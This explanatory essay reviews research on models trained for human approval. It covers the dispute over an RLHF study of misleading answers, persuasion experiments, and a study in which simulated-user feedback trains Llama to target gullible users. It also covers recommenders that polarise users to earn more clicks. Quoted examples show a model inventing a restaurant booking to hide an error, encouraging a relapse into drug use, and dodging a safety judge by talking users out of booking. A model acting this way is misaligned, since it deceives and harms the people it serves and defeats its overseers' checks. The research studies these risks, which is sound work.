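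One possible reason is that a sleeper agent behaves in two distinct ways, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. A model that has learned a persuasive habit uses it all the time. If it also has no information that its answer is wrong, its internal activity may not distinguish that answer from a right one.

### What the critics found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. In the reading task, neither the model that wrote the answers nor the model that scored them had the information it needed.

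The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could not check the argument against the text and could reward only how convincing it seemed.

The answering model was given only the first 482 tokens of the story, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these openings contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified about 86–88% as insufficient. The answering model therefore could not learn to choose correctly on most questions, though it could still learn to argue better.

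Rerunning the original training with the general reward model raised the score while accuracy fell somewhat, as in the published results. The trained model also gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. Its choice no longer had much to do with the question, though it still produced an argument each time.

They then gave both models the full story, which meant switching to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model that can handle longer texts. They also had the model reason before it answered, and marked which of its quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy now rose to about 70% during training, and the score rose with it.

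Because they had changed several things at once, they ran another version with the new model and prompts but with the text still missing. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which shows how much the full story mattered. But accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, so the older model or the original prompts must have contributed to the original decline.

The programming task had milder versions of the same problem. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long, so their endings were cut off. Programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

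Chandna and colleagues' own evidence is also incomplete. They retrained the model in only one of the three original settings, the reading task with the general reward model, and used no human evaluators. The corrected model still got about 30% of its answers wrong, and they did not measure how convincing those answers were. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that deployed products trained on users' feedback have shown the effect. But they doubt that the original experiment reveals much about how often models learn to mislead when developers train them on paid annotators' judgements.

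Wen and colleagues replied that they had designed the supervision to be flawed. They argued that withholding the story imitated a realistic judge, because people with little time cannot check a long text either. They had not told the model to deceive anyone, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that cutting long inputs is common in training software, even if the richest companies can avoid it.

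The critics replied that earlier studies that withheld the text from judges gave them other help, such as verified quotations or an opponent arguing the other side. They also objected that the original paper had presented its method as standard RLHF without discussing the missing text. An appendix table omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but also from the answering model's inputs, so readers could hardly have worked out what each model saw.

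### What remains of the result

The critique leaves the human measurements intact. Evaluators who had some relevant experience, and money at stake, accepted many more wrong outputs after training.

The claim that standard practice caused this is much weaker, at least for reading. A developer would normally give a reading assistant the text, and when Chandna and colleagues did so, training made the model more accurate. In the earlier effort model, a reward model with no access to the story detects almost no false appearance. If the answering model also has access to too little of the story, it can do little to improve quality, and almost all the available gain comes from appearance.

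The reading experiment may therefore show what training does when a model can't determine the correct answer. The format made this worse, because the model had to choose an answer and defend it, and could get no reward for saying that it didn't have enough information to decide.

Real assistants sometimes face this problem. For example, the tenant might ask about her lease without supplying it, and an honest assistant would tell her that it couldn't know the answer. Training will favour that reply only if evaluators rate it higher than a confident guess, and neither group of researchers tested whether they do.

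The programming result is more reliable, because the model saw about two-thirds of the problems in full and evaluators could run the code. But the training score was based on only the two easiest tests, so the result illustrates what can happen when checks are weak and is poor evidence about developers who check thoroughly. Both tasks also used small models that are now several years old, and a stronger model would solve more of the problems outright.

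### Training for persuasion

In other experiments, researchers have trained or instructed models to persuade people and then checked whether the models' claims were true. These experiments can show what happens to accuracy when the score depends only on how people react. Because persuasion was the stated aim, we can't use them to learn whether models become persuasive when nobody wants them to.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*) reports experiments with 19 language models and almost 77,000 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking to a model that was trying to change their minds. Another language model, with access to web search, then checked the factual claims. Its accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with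 those of professional fact-checkers.

One of the researchers' methods closely resembles RLHF. They trained a reward model on about 56,000 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. They also trained models to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The table shows how these methods affected two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, and how a newer version of GPT-4o compared with an older one.

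| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Model imitates persuasive conversations | No significant change | +4.9 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |

Selecting replies for their effect on people made the open models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, while imitating successful conversations did neither. Accuracy fell much more between the GPT-4o versions, but outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed in training, so that comparison can't identify the cause.

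Instructions had a similar effect. Of eight persuasion strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. Under that instruction, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, and those that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. But the falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. Telling Llama 3.1 405B to fabricate information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they found no evidence that inaccuracy added to persuasiveness. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. The models apparently lost accuracy as a side effect of making more claims, because listeners did little to penalise false ones.

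Newer models show the same link between persuasion and the number of claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested several, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against human persuaders. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, changed people's opinions by an average of 8.3 points. The AI models changed opinions by 4.6 points more.

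The AI models made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to messages of human length at human speed, the models made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across the conditions tested, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If a developer trained a system on these people's reactions, a false claim might receive about as much reward as a true one and would often take less work to produce.

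Evaluators would not necessarily do as badly. The participants were there to discuss politics, and nobody had asked them to check the claims, whereas Wen and colleagues paid people to find mistakes. Much of the persuasion also wore off. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A persuasive model can also be accurate. Some of the models in the 2026 experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less so. Since listeners rarely noticed false claims, Hackenburg and colleagues expect accuracy to depend mainly on how developers train, instruct and oversee their models.

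## How models trained on user feedback single out susceptible users

A model usually knows nothing about the evaluator grading its reply, so training on evaluators' judgements can favour only tricks that work on people in general. But users describe their problems at length, and some assistants keep notes on them between conversations. Training on users' feedback could therefore teach a model to treat different people differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They use *feedback gaming* to mean getting good feedback in ways that do not serve the person giving it.

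### The training loop

The experiment began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model from Meta that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users. Training went in rounds:

1. Llama held thousands of short conversations, each opening with a different situation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written about 130,000 of these openings.
2. A model playing the user rated each reply from 1 to 10 from that user's point of view.
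3. The researchers' software marked the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest.
4. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) adjusted Llama to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely.
5. The adjusted Llama began the next round.

KTO suits this kind of feedback because it needs only a rating of a single reply, and users rarely see two replies to compare. Training rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how harmful or deceptive the conversations had become.

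### What the model learned in four settings

In one conversation, a user wants a table for two at a rooftop restaurant for an anniversary. The assistant tries to book it but gets an error that the user cannot see. The original Llama generally mentioned such errors. The trained model said it had booked a table for Friday at 7:30 p.m. and wished the couple a wonderful evening.

The lie earned a good rating because the simulated user disliked errors and had no way to check. The couple would presumably find out at the restaurant, but only after the rating had been given. This is much like the hidden installation failure in Lang and colleagues' example, except that here a language model learned the behaviour from ratings. Llama also learned to avoid admitting the failure by asking for more details as if nothing had gone wrong, or by questioning whether the user should book at all.

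The other three settings gave these results:

- **Therapy talk.** Users described a temptation such as gambling, drugs or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. Llama learned to encourage them. A pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. Llama called the plan clever and advised her on how to keep anyone from noticing.
- **Advice on an action.** Users were unsure whether to do something risky. If they did it, they enjoyed it and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Llama learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. For example, it suggested that a transplant patient could skip a dose of the drug that prevents organ rejection.
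- **Political questions.** Users' wording hinted at their politics. Llama often agreed with them even before training, and afterwards it agreed with extreme views too, including support for political violence.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised the researchers, because under KTO new behaviour arises only through random variation in a model's replies, and a safety-trained model rarely produces very harmful ones. Small differences in rating between mostly harmless replies were apparently enough to start the process. The same thing happened with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest about three times the size of Llama. Some of the behaviour also spread between settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice on actions consistently lied about bookings.

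### When only 2% of users are susceptible

Treating every user in the booking task as susceptible is reasonable, because none of them can see the error, but it is much less so in therapy, where many people would rather hear a hard truth than an excuse. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour, and the others rewarded advice against it. Llama also saw notes about each user, which might describe a susceptible user as depending on the chatbot and believing whatever it said, and one of the others as independent.

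Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, Llama learned to encourage them in harmful behaviour while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It treated susceptible users about as badly as it had when they were more common.

To illustrate the difference, the researchers wrote two almost identical descriptions of a man who had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When he was described as independent, Llama offered to help him explore the causes of his anger. When he was described as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were weak and that his wife should be more submissive.

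The researchers suggest in a blog post of the same title that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. A language model can learn about Paris even though very little of its training text is about the city. Similarly, a popular assistant could have enough susceptible users to learn from even if they made up only 2% of its users, since 2% of a million is 20,000 people.

### Why averages and standard tests can miss it

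A small calculation shows why training favours this behaviour and why it is hard to see. Suppose that 2% of users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 3, and that everyone else does the reverse. Suppose also that some trait appears in the notes of 90% of susceptible users and 1% of the others. The share of users with the trait who are susceptible is then

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.01} \approx 65\%.$$

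Encouraging a user with the trait therefore earns a higher rating, on average, than giving honest advice, although the trait is an imperfect guide.

| Behaviour | Average rating | Harmful replies, all users | Harmful replies, susceptible users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 8.88 | 0% | 0% |
| Encourages users with the trait | 8.93 | 2.8% | 90% |
| Encourages everyone | 3.12 | 100% | 100% |

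A developer who compared only the averages would see satisfaction rise slightly and more than 97% of replies remain harmless. Someone who read a hundred random conversations would probably find two or three bad replies and might dismiss them as occasional slips. Test questions without notes about the user would reveal no problem.

When Williams and colleagues trained a Llama model with only 2% of users susceptible, it learned to target those users but looked slightly safer than the original on tests of sycophancy and toxic language. The sycophancy benchmark, from Sharma and colleagues, measures how far a user's stated opinion sways a model's answers to quiz questions, and higher scores mean more sycophancy. The original model scored 0.14. After therapy training, the score was 0.21 when every user was susceptible and 0.13 when 2% were. On the toxicity test, the share of prompts that drew at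 least one toxic completion in 25 attempts was 12% before training, 18% when every user was susceptible and 10% when 2% were.

Part of the problem is that these benchmarks were not designed to detect manipulation. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier sycophancy tests measured only agreement with users' stated beliefs that researchers could check against a correct answer. Such tests miss replies that flatter a user's image of himself. For example, telling a gambler that he is bold for taking risks might not contradict anything in an answer key.

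Adding users' notes to the test questions would probably help. In the discussion under the blog post, the researchers suggest that a developer could afford to run such tests periodically on every user's stored notes, but they expect the tests to miss some of the harm.

### Safeguards that helped and safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to keep the benefits of user feedback without the manipulation. One was to mix in ordinary safety training, using public datasets of good and bad replies. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but made little difference overall, even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark results, so a developer who relied on them would think the safeguard had worked. A therapy model trained this way scored 0.06 on the quiz test and 4% on the toxicity test, much better than the original Llama, but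 it still encouraged users to harm themselves.

The other method was a veto, in which GPT-4o-mini screened the conversations before each update and removed any it classified as harmful. The researchers tried versions with a simple instruction, a long list of principles and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried using the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Vetoes often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting, and the vetoes failed in two ways.

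In therapy talk and political questions, the judge recognised most of the harmful conversations. By the end of therapy training it was rejecting almost all of them, yet Llama kept producing them. The researchers think Llama learned from the borderline conversations that the judge let through. If a mildly indulgent reply gets a higher reward than a neutral one, training pushes the model towards indulgence, and the model may become more indulgent than any example it learned from. Removing every clearly harmful example may therefore not prevent harmful behaviour. The judge could still block most of these replies after training, before they reach a user.

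In the booking task, the judge stopped Llama from inventing reservations, but Llama then learned to talk users out of booking. When the ticket system failed for someone who wanted a weekend pass to a film festival, Llama agreed that reading subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. This kept the rating up without a false statement. The judge missed the tactic, although it could see the failed request and its instructions named hiding an error as an example of deception. A user who decides not to go may never learn that the booking failed, whereas one with a false reservation eventually discovers the lie. Carroll (2024), in *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the experiment, compares this to whack-a-mole, since the reward for manipulation remains after each trick is blocked.

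### What the model wrote about its reasons

The researchers had not asked Llama to reason in writing during training. Afterwards, they took a therapy model for which 10% of the training users had been susceptible, gave it a private scratchpad and told it to plan its reply there. They told it to state its goals, explain why it had them and keep asking why until it reached the "root" of its motivation.

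One test user was a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was tempted to take some to get through the week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model wrote in its scratchpad that the drug would help him keep his job and feel worthy. It also wrote a plan to avoid mentioning the harm and to validate his beliefs so that he would keep coming back. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it wrote a plan to help him avoid a relapse.

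Most of the harmful plans were justified as good for the user. To make that justification as difficult as possible, the researchers wrote notes saying that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. Llama still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. In one, it wrote in its scratchpad that the doctors expected him to die if he *didn't* take the drug, the opposite of what was in the notes. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, by analogy with people who build arguments for what they already want to do. Openly malicious reasoning was rare, although one scratchpad included the goal of keeping control over the user's life.

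The scratchpads are weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate people. Other researchers have found that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. The model was also instructed to give motives, so it may have invented some. Using a scratchpad also changed the behaviour it was supposed to explain. In the booking task, Llama stopped making up reservations when it used one, though it still did not mention the error.

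The experiment shows that training selected the harmful behaviour and that the behaviour adapted to the user, but neither requires the model to have had a plan. Nobody ran Ward and colleagues' test of intention here, which is to guarantee the user's approval and see whether the encouragement stops. Whatever produced the scratchpads, a monitor that searched them for admissions of bad intent would miss most of the harmful cases.

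### How much the simulation can show

The 2% result depends on notes that made it nearly explicit which users were susceptible. A critic on the forum LessWrong objected that Llama had not learned to identify these users, because the prompt already identified them. Carroll, posting there as micahcarroll, agreed that this was a poor design choice. But he argued that it probably made the harmful behaviour harder to learn, since a safety-trained model tends to be more careful with someone described as gullible.

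Follow-up experiments support him to some extent. In each of them, half the users were susceptible:

- When the only difference in the notes was a liking for red or blue, Llama learned to target the users who liked red. It learned this faster than it had with notes about gullibility.
- When there were no notes and the opening messages differed only subtly, it struggled to tell users apart after one message but managed with two.
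- When the openings were identical, it had to learn about users from the conversation itself. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

The colour experiment shows that the model can single out susceptible users by a detail that correlates with their weakness, even if nothing describes the weakness itself. The experiment with identical openings is closest to what a real assistant might face, but its result would not apply directly to a population in which 2% are susceptible. At the same error rates, only about 7% of the users Llama encouraged would be susceptible. With the ratings in the earlier calculation, encouraging this whole group would lower its average score. Training would then favour either better detection or honesty with everyone, and the experiments don't show which. Carroll agrees that longer conversations without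 a perfect cue need more study.

The researchers also wrote the users' weaknesses into the simulation. In conversations about overspending, for instance, the model that rated replies for susceptible users was told that the user wanted the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The researchers therefore assumed that some people's judgement is exploitable and tested whether training finds and reinforces ways to exploit it. The experiment cannot show how common such people are. Williams and colleagues reply that a small minority is enough, and that repeatedly deploying these models to real people would be expensive and possibly unethical. They cite Wen and colleagues' study of human evaluators as support, but the flaws in its reading task make that support weaker than it first seemed.

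Some of the rules were also unrealistic, as the researchers acknowledge. The booking system always failed, and users who took a harmful action always enjoyed it. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so the couple had no chance to give a thumbs-down after going to the restaurant. Training over as many as ten exchanges was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse. The researchers wanted to find out whether manipulation could emerge in plausible situations, and their results provide little evidence of how often it does.

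The LessWrong critic called the work a "toy demonstration" and cited an Anthropic experiment in which models tampered with their own reward in only 7 of 36,000 trials. Carroll thinks "toy" is unfair, and suspects that the Anthropic models found it harder to discover what would earn reward. In his own experiment, each small step towards telling users what they wanted to hear could raise the rating. If he is right, manipulation is most likely where a model can reach it through small changes, each earning slightly more approval than the last. He also points out that targeting is only one of the findings. The booking lie works on everyone, so an assistant doesn't have to identify vulnerable users.

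### Simulated shoppers, voters and followers

Training for an audience's approval had a similar effect in a different kind of simulation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimised language models to compete for customers, votes and attention on social media. The models became more successful, but also more misleading:

| Setting | Gain | Change in content |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
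| Elections | 4.9% gain in vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Misleading content increased even when the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. These increases are relative, so they don't measure how common the content was. A 188.6% increase in disinformation could be a rise from 1% of posts to about 3%, or from 20% to about 58%.

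These audiences were targets of persuasion, while the restaurant couple had asked the assistant for help. People usually know that an advertisement serves the seller and can discount it, but they have less reason to suspect an assistant that confirms their booking. The developers' interests also differ, because a seller may profit from a model that misleads shoppers, while a booking service that invents reservations may lose the customers it deceives when they find out.

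## Changing what users want in order to satisfy them

A system can earn better feedback by changing what its users want, as well as by misleading them, as the assistant that invented a restaurant booking did. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) imagine a user, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it soothes her. Alice goes back to eating badly, stops minding, and ends up truly satisfied.

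The assistant might do this without saying anything false, so checking its replies against the facts could find nothing wrong. By the end, Alice would approve of all of it. To detect the problem, someone would have to compare what she wanted at the start with what she wants now.

### An incentive to influence

A recommendation can affect a user's feedback in two ways:

$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \text{feedback now}$$

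$$\text{recommendation} \rightarrow \text{user's state} \rightarrow \text{later feedback}$$

An objective has an *incentive to influence* if changing the person who determines its score can raise that score. In the second path, this incentive exists when a recommendation can change the user's state (including her tastes, beliefs, moods and habits), the new state produces better feedback, and the objective counts that later feedback.

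*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses an example to show why it is hard to design a recommender without the second path. Two students have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because he recognised his friends in the photographs. The recommender has identical records for both, but they will probably respond differently to an article about national politics. Their feedback depends on interests that the records don't capture, and what they read can change those interests.

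Suppose a recommender can show a user neutral or provocative content. Neutral content gets 5 clicks every week. Provocative content gets only 3 in the first week, but it changes the user's taste and gets 8 a week after that.

| Content | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Provocative | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 27 |

The *time horizon* is the period over which the objective adds up feedback. With a horizon of one week, the recommender does best with neutral content. With a horizon of four weeks, provocative content wins by 27 to 20. If changing the user costs $c$ clicks in the first week and gains $g$ clicks in each later week, it pays over a horizon of $H$ weeks when

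$$g(H-1) > c.$$

Here $c$ is 2 and $g$ is 3, so two weeks are enough. A larger initial loss only delays the point at which the change becomes worthwhile. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases where only one change in the user is possible and it is irreversible. If average feedback after the change is higher than any average the system could sustain without it, causing the change becomes the best strategy once the time horizon is long enough.

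A short horizon doesn't remove every incentive of this kind. Suppose neutral content earns 5 clicks a week, while clickbait earns 7 in the first week but only 3 a week after that, because users stop trusting the feed. Clickbait earns more clicks over one week, but over four weeks it earns 16 and neutral content earns 20. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Although a longer horizon discourages influence that reduces clicks later, it also encourages influence that takes time to increase them.

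### How retraining can lengthen the horizon

Developers routinely retrain recommenders on recent data, which can reward slow influence even if every score covers a single week. Suppose a developer tries provocative content on a tenth of users for two weeks. These users each click 3 times in the first week and 8 times in the second, while users shown neutral content click 5 times a week. Provocative content looks better on the second week's data alone, so the developer moves another tenth of users to it. The new group clicks 3 times each and the original group 8 times, for an average of 5.5, which is still above 5. If the developer adds a tenth each week, the average keeps rising. Every decision uses one week's clicks, but the developer ends up with the same content they would have chosen by scoring clicks over four weeks.

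Some of this week's clicks may be possible only because of what users were shown last week, so it is a mistake to credit them to this week's content. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study similar effects in learning algorithms in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the data it will receive later. For instance, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its predictions or make its users more predictable, either by changing their interests or by driving away those who are hard to predict. They call an incentive to cause such a shift *hidden* if the system learns as though it did not exist, and *revealed* if a change in the training method leads the system to learn to act on it.

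One experiment tested this with a small game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's score. A program trained only on the current round should therefore defect, and with ordinary training the programs almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each copy still trained on the current round alone, but large populations often learned to cooperate. Copies that had been cooperating entered each round with an advantage, so selection favoured them. A developer does something similar by trying several versions of a recommender and keeping the one with the best figures after a month.

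Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward each action will bring, also failed in three of five runs, even without selection among copies. In those runs, the program cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it seldom changed its behaviour, cooperation usually followed cooperation, and the method attributed the benefit of the previous move to the current one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article raised a user's interest in its topic, and users came back more often the better the top article suited them. Population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience often shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, population-based training changed users' interests more than ordinary training did only when accuracy was above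 60%, which suggests that a recommender has to be fairly good before it can exploit the incentive to change them. The researchers built the possibility of changing users into the simulation, so it shows how a training method can amplify such changes but not whether real readers respond this way.

### Simulated recommenders that change their users

Kasirzadeh and Evans asked whether a recommender would learn to change users on purpose, or at least in a way that depended on the change increasing its reward. They call this *user tampering*. Their test compares a recommender trained normally with one trained in a world where recommendations cannot affect users' preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the first is exploiting its influence on users.

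Their simulated recommender suggested 30 articles to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75% chance. The researchers based this rule loosely on studies in which exposure to opposing views increased polarisation.

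The recommender, trained by Q-learning to maximise clicks, learned a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it identified which side the user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the *opposing* side, which earned few clicks but hardened the user's views. It spent the second half showing articles from the user's own side, which the user was now much more likely to click on. It used the same strategy on partisan users it had not been trained on. To centrists, whom it could not polarise, it recommended what they already liked.

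This strategy gained surprisingly little over a crude alternative that recommended at random for ten rounds and then stuck with the most successful source. The recommender nevertheless learned the polarising strategy every time the researchers retrained it. A platform might therefore lose little by avoiding this strategy, but a developer who looked only at clicks would have no reason to notice the problem.

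*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tried to measure how much a recommender changes people's tastes. In its simulation, users gradually adopted whatever tastes their feed made easier to satisfy. The paper valued the items users chose in three ways: by the users' tastes at the time, their tastes at the start, and the tastes they would have developed with a random feed, which stood in for having no recommender.

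| Recommender's horizon | Value by current tastes | Value by initial tastes | Value by tastes under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |

The long-horizon recommender looks better than the one-step recommender if only users' current tastes count. The choices its users ended up making had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The one-step recommender pushed users towards the same tastes, but less strongly.

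Carroll and colleagues trained a model on users' past choices to forecast how a new recommender would change their tastes, so that a company could check before releasing it. Judged by users' initial tastes, the long-horizon recommender's results were worth −0.08, but the model forecast 1.28. It still correctly ranked that recommender below a version that the researchers had trained to avoid changing users' tastes. The method has not been tested on real people, whose tastes depend on much more than their feed, and the researchers chose a setting in which the incentive to change users' tastes would affect how a long-horizon recommender behaved.

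### Whose preferences count?

The table of values supports three different judgements of the same feed, and choosing between them is partly an ethical question. Suppose a student finds maths dull and would rather skip it, but a teaching program gets her to persevere and she comes to love it. A man tries a game that he soon craves. A moderate voter uses a news feed that turns her into a committed partisan, and she is glad of the change. The table shows whether each change would be acceptable under several standards.

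| Preferences that count | Maths program | Addictive game | Partisan feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | No | No | No |
| After the change | Yes | Yes, unless he regrets it | Yes |
| At each moment | Yes, if her enjoyment lasts long enough | Yes, while playing satisfies him | Yes, if she enjoys it for long enough |
| Without the system | No, if she would still dislike maths | No, unless he would have got hooked anyway | No, unless she would have become partisan anyway |
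| On reflection | Probably yes | Probably no | People will disagree |

Relying on earlier preferences protects the voter and the player but would leave the student disliking maths. It also preserves bad preferences along with good ones. If the man was already addicted when the system learned what he wanted, the system would keep him addicted. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*.

This standard also does not always stop a system from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him writing, however miserable he became.

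People often judge an experience more accurately once they have had it, which is the appeal of using their later preferences. The student, for example, knows more about maths after the program than before. But a system scored by later preferences can do anything to people as long as it leaves them pleased, so it has an even stronger incentive to influence them than one scored moment by moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual form of RLHF for chatbots resembles this standard, since evaluators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

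Most recommenders trained on clicks score each moment by the preferences the user has at that moment. This lets the person having an experience judge it, which seems fair, but it can also reward the system for changing what the user wants. In the clicks example, many weeks of high scores after the user stops objecting can outweigh a few weeks of low scores beforehand.

Judging a system by what someone would have wanted without it avoids lock-in, since people's tastes are free to develop. But by this standard, the maths program gets no credit for teaching the student something she would not have learned otherwise. "Without the system" is also ambiguous for a news feed. The voter might have read posts in chronological order, used a rival app or given up social media, and each could have led her to different views.

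Asking what a person would endorse on reflection gives the most plausible verdicts, but somebody has to decide what that is. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users directly, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This would help the man with the game, who may well say he wants to play less. It would help less with the voter, because the feed may have shaped the beliefs she reflects with. Platforms also have a financial incentive not to ask some of these questions.

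Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule that allows a change only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. This rule blocks the partisan feed, because the moderate voter objects. It also blocks the maths program if the student's initial dislike is strong enough. In some of their examples, they find that the rule allows the system only to do nothing.

The maths program and the partisan feed are hard to distinguish because in both cases the person objects beforehand and approves afterwards. No rule based only on her approval at different times can accept one and reject the other. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by keeping the numbers in an example but changing the story, which can make an objectionable influence seem desirable.

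The difference has to come from somewhere else, such as how the change happened. The student came to see what is interesting about maths, whereas the voter may have seen posts that the software chose because they made her angry. This is Klenk's distinction between influence that aims to reveal reasons and influence that is indifferent to them. If she had become a partisan because the feed gave her a fair view of the evidence, the objection would be much weaker. Consent matters too, since someone who asks a program to teach her maths has agreed to let it change her, while few people open a news app to have their politics changed.

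Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single formula will settle the matter, but they don't consider the problem hopeless. People help their friends and children acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count, and AI systems might do the same.

### Evidence from real feeds

The best evidence about real recommenders is about what they show people. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now called X, in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants then answered questions about both sets, mixed in random order.

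Twitter ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them. The tweets it selected expressed more anger than the most recent tweets did, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the recent tweets varied). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Reading them made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

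Participants did not prefer the political tweets that the ranking selected, so it can't be defended as giving people the political tweets they wanted. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking, so it was apparently better at drawing reactions than at finding political tweets that people valued.

This is good evidence that optimising for engagement can exploit tastes and impulses people already have, but not that their tastes changed, because Milli and colleagues compared two sets of tweets at one moment and recorded people's immediate emotional reactions.

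To show that a system changed users' tastes, researchers must also rule out that users sought the content themselves. Milli and colleagues point to later studies in which YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links from other sites, although many observers had believed that recommendations led them there step by step. Surveys leave the same ambiguity. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* describes a poll in which Americans preferred chronological feeds to algorithmic ones by 46% to 26%, but the heaviest users of social media preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Heavy use may have created that preference, or people who already had it may use social media more.

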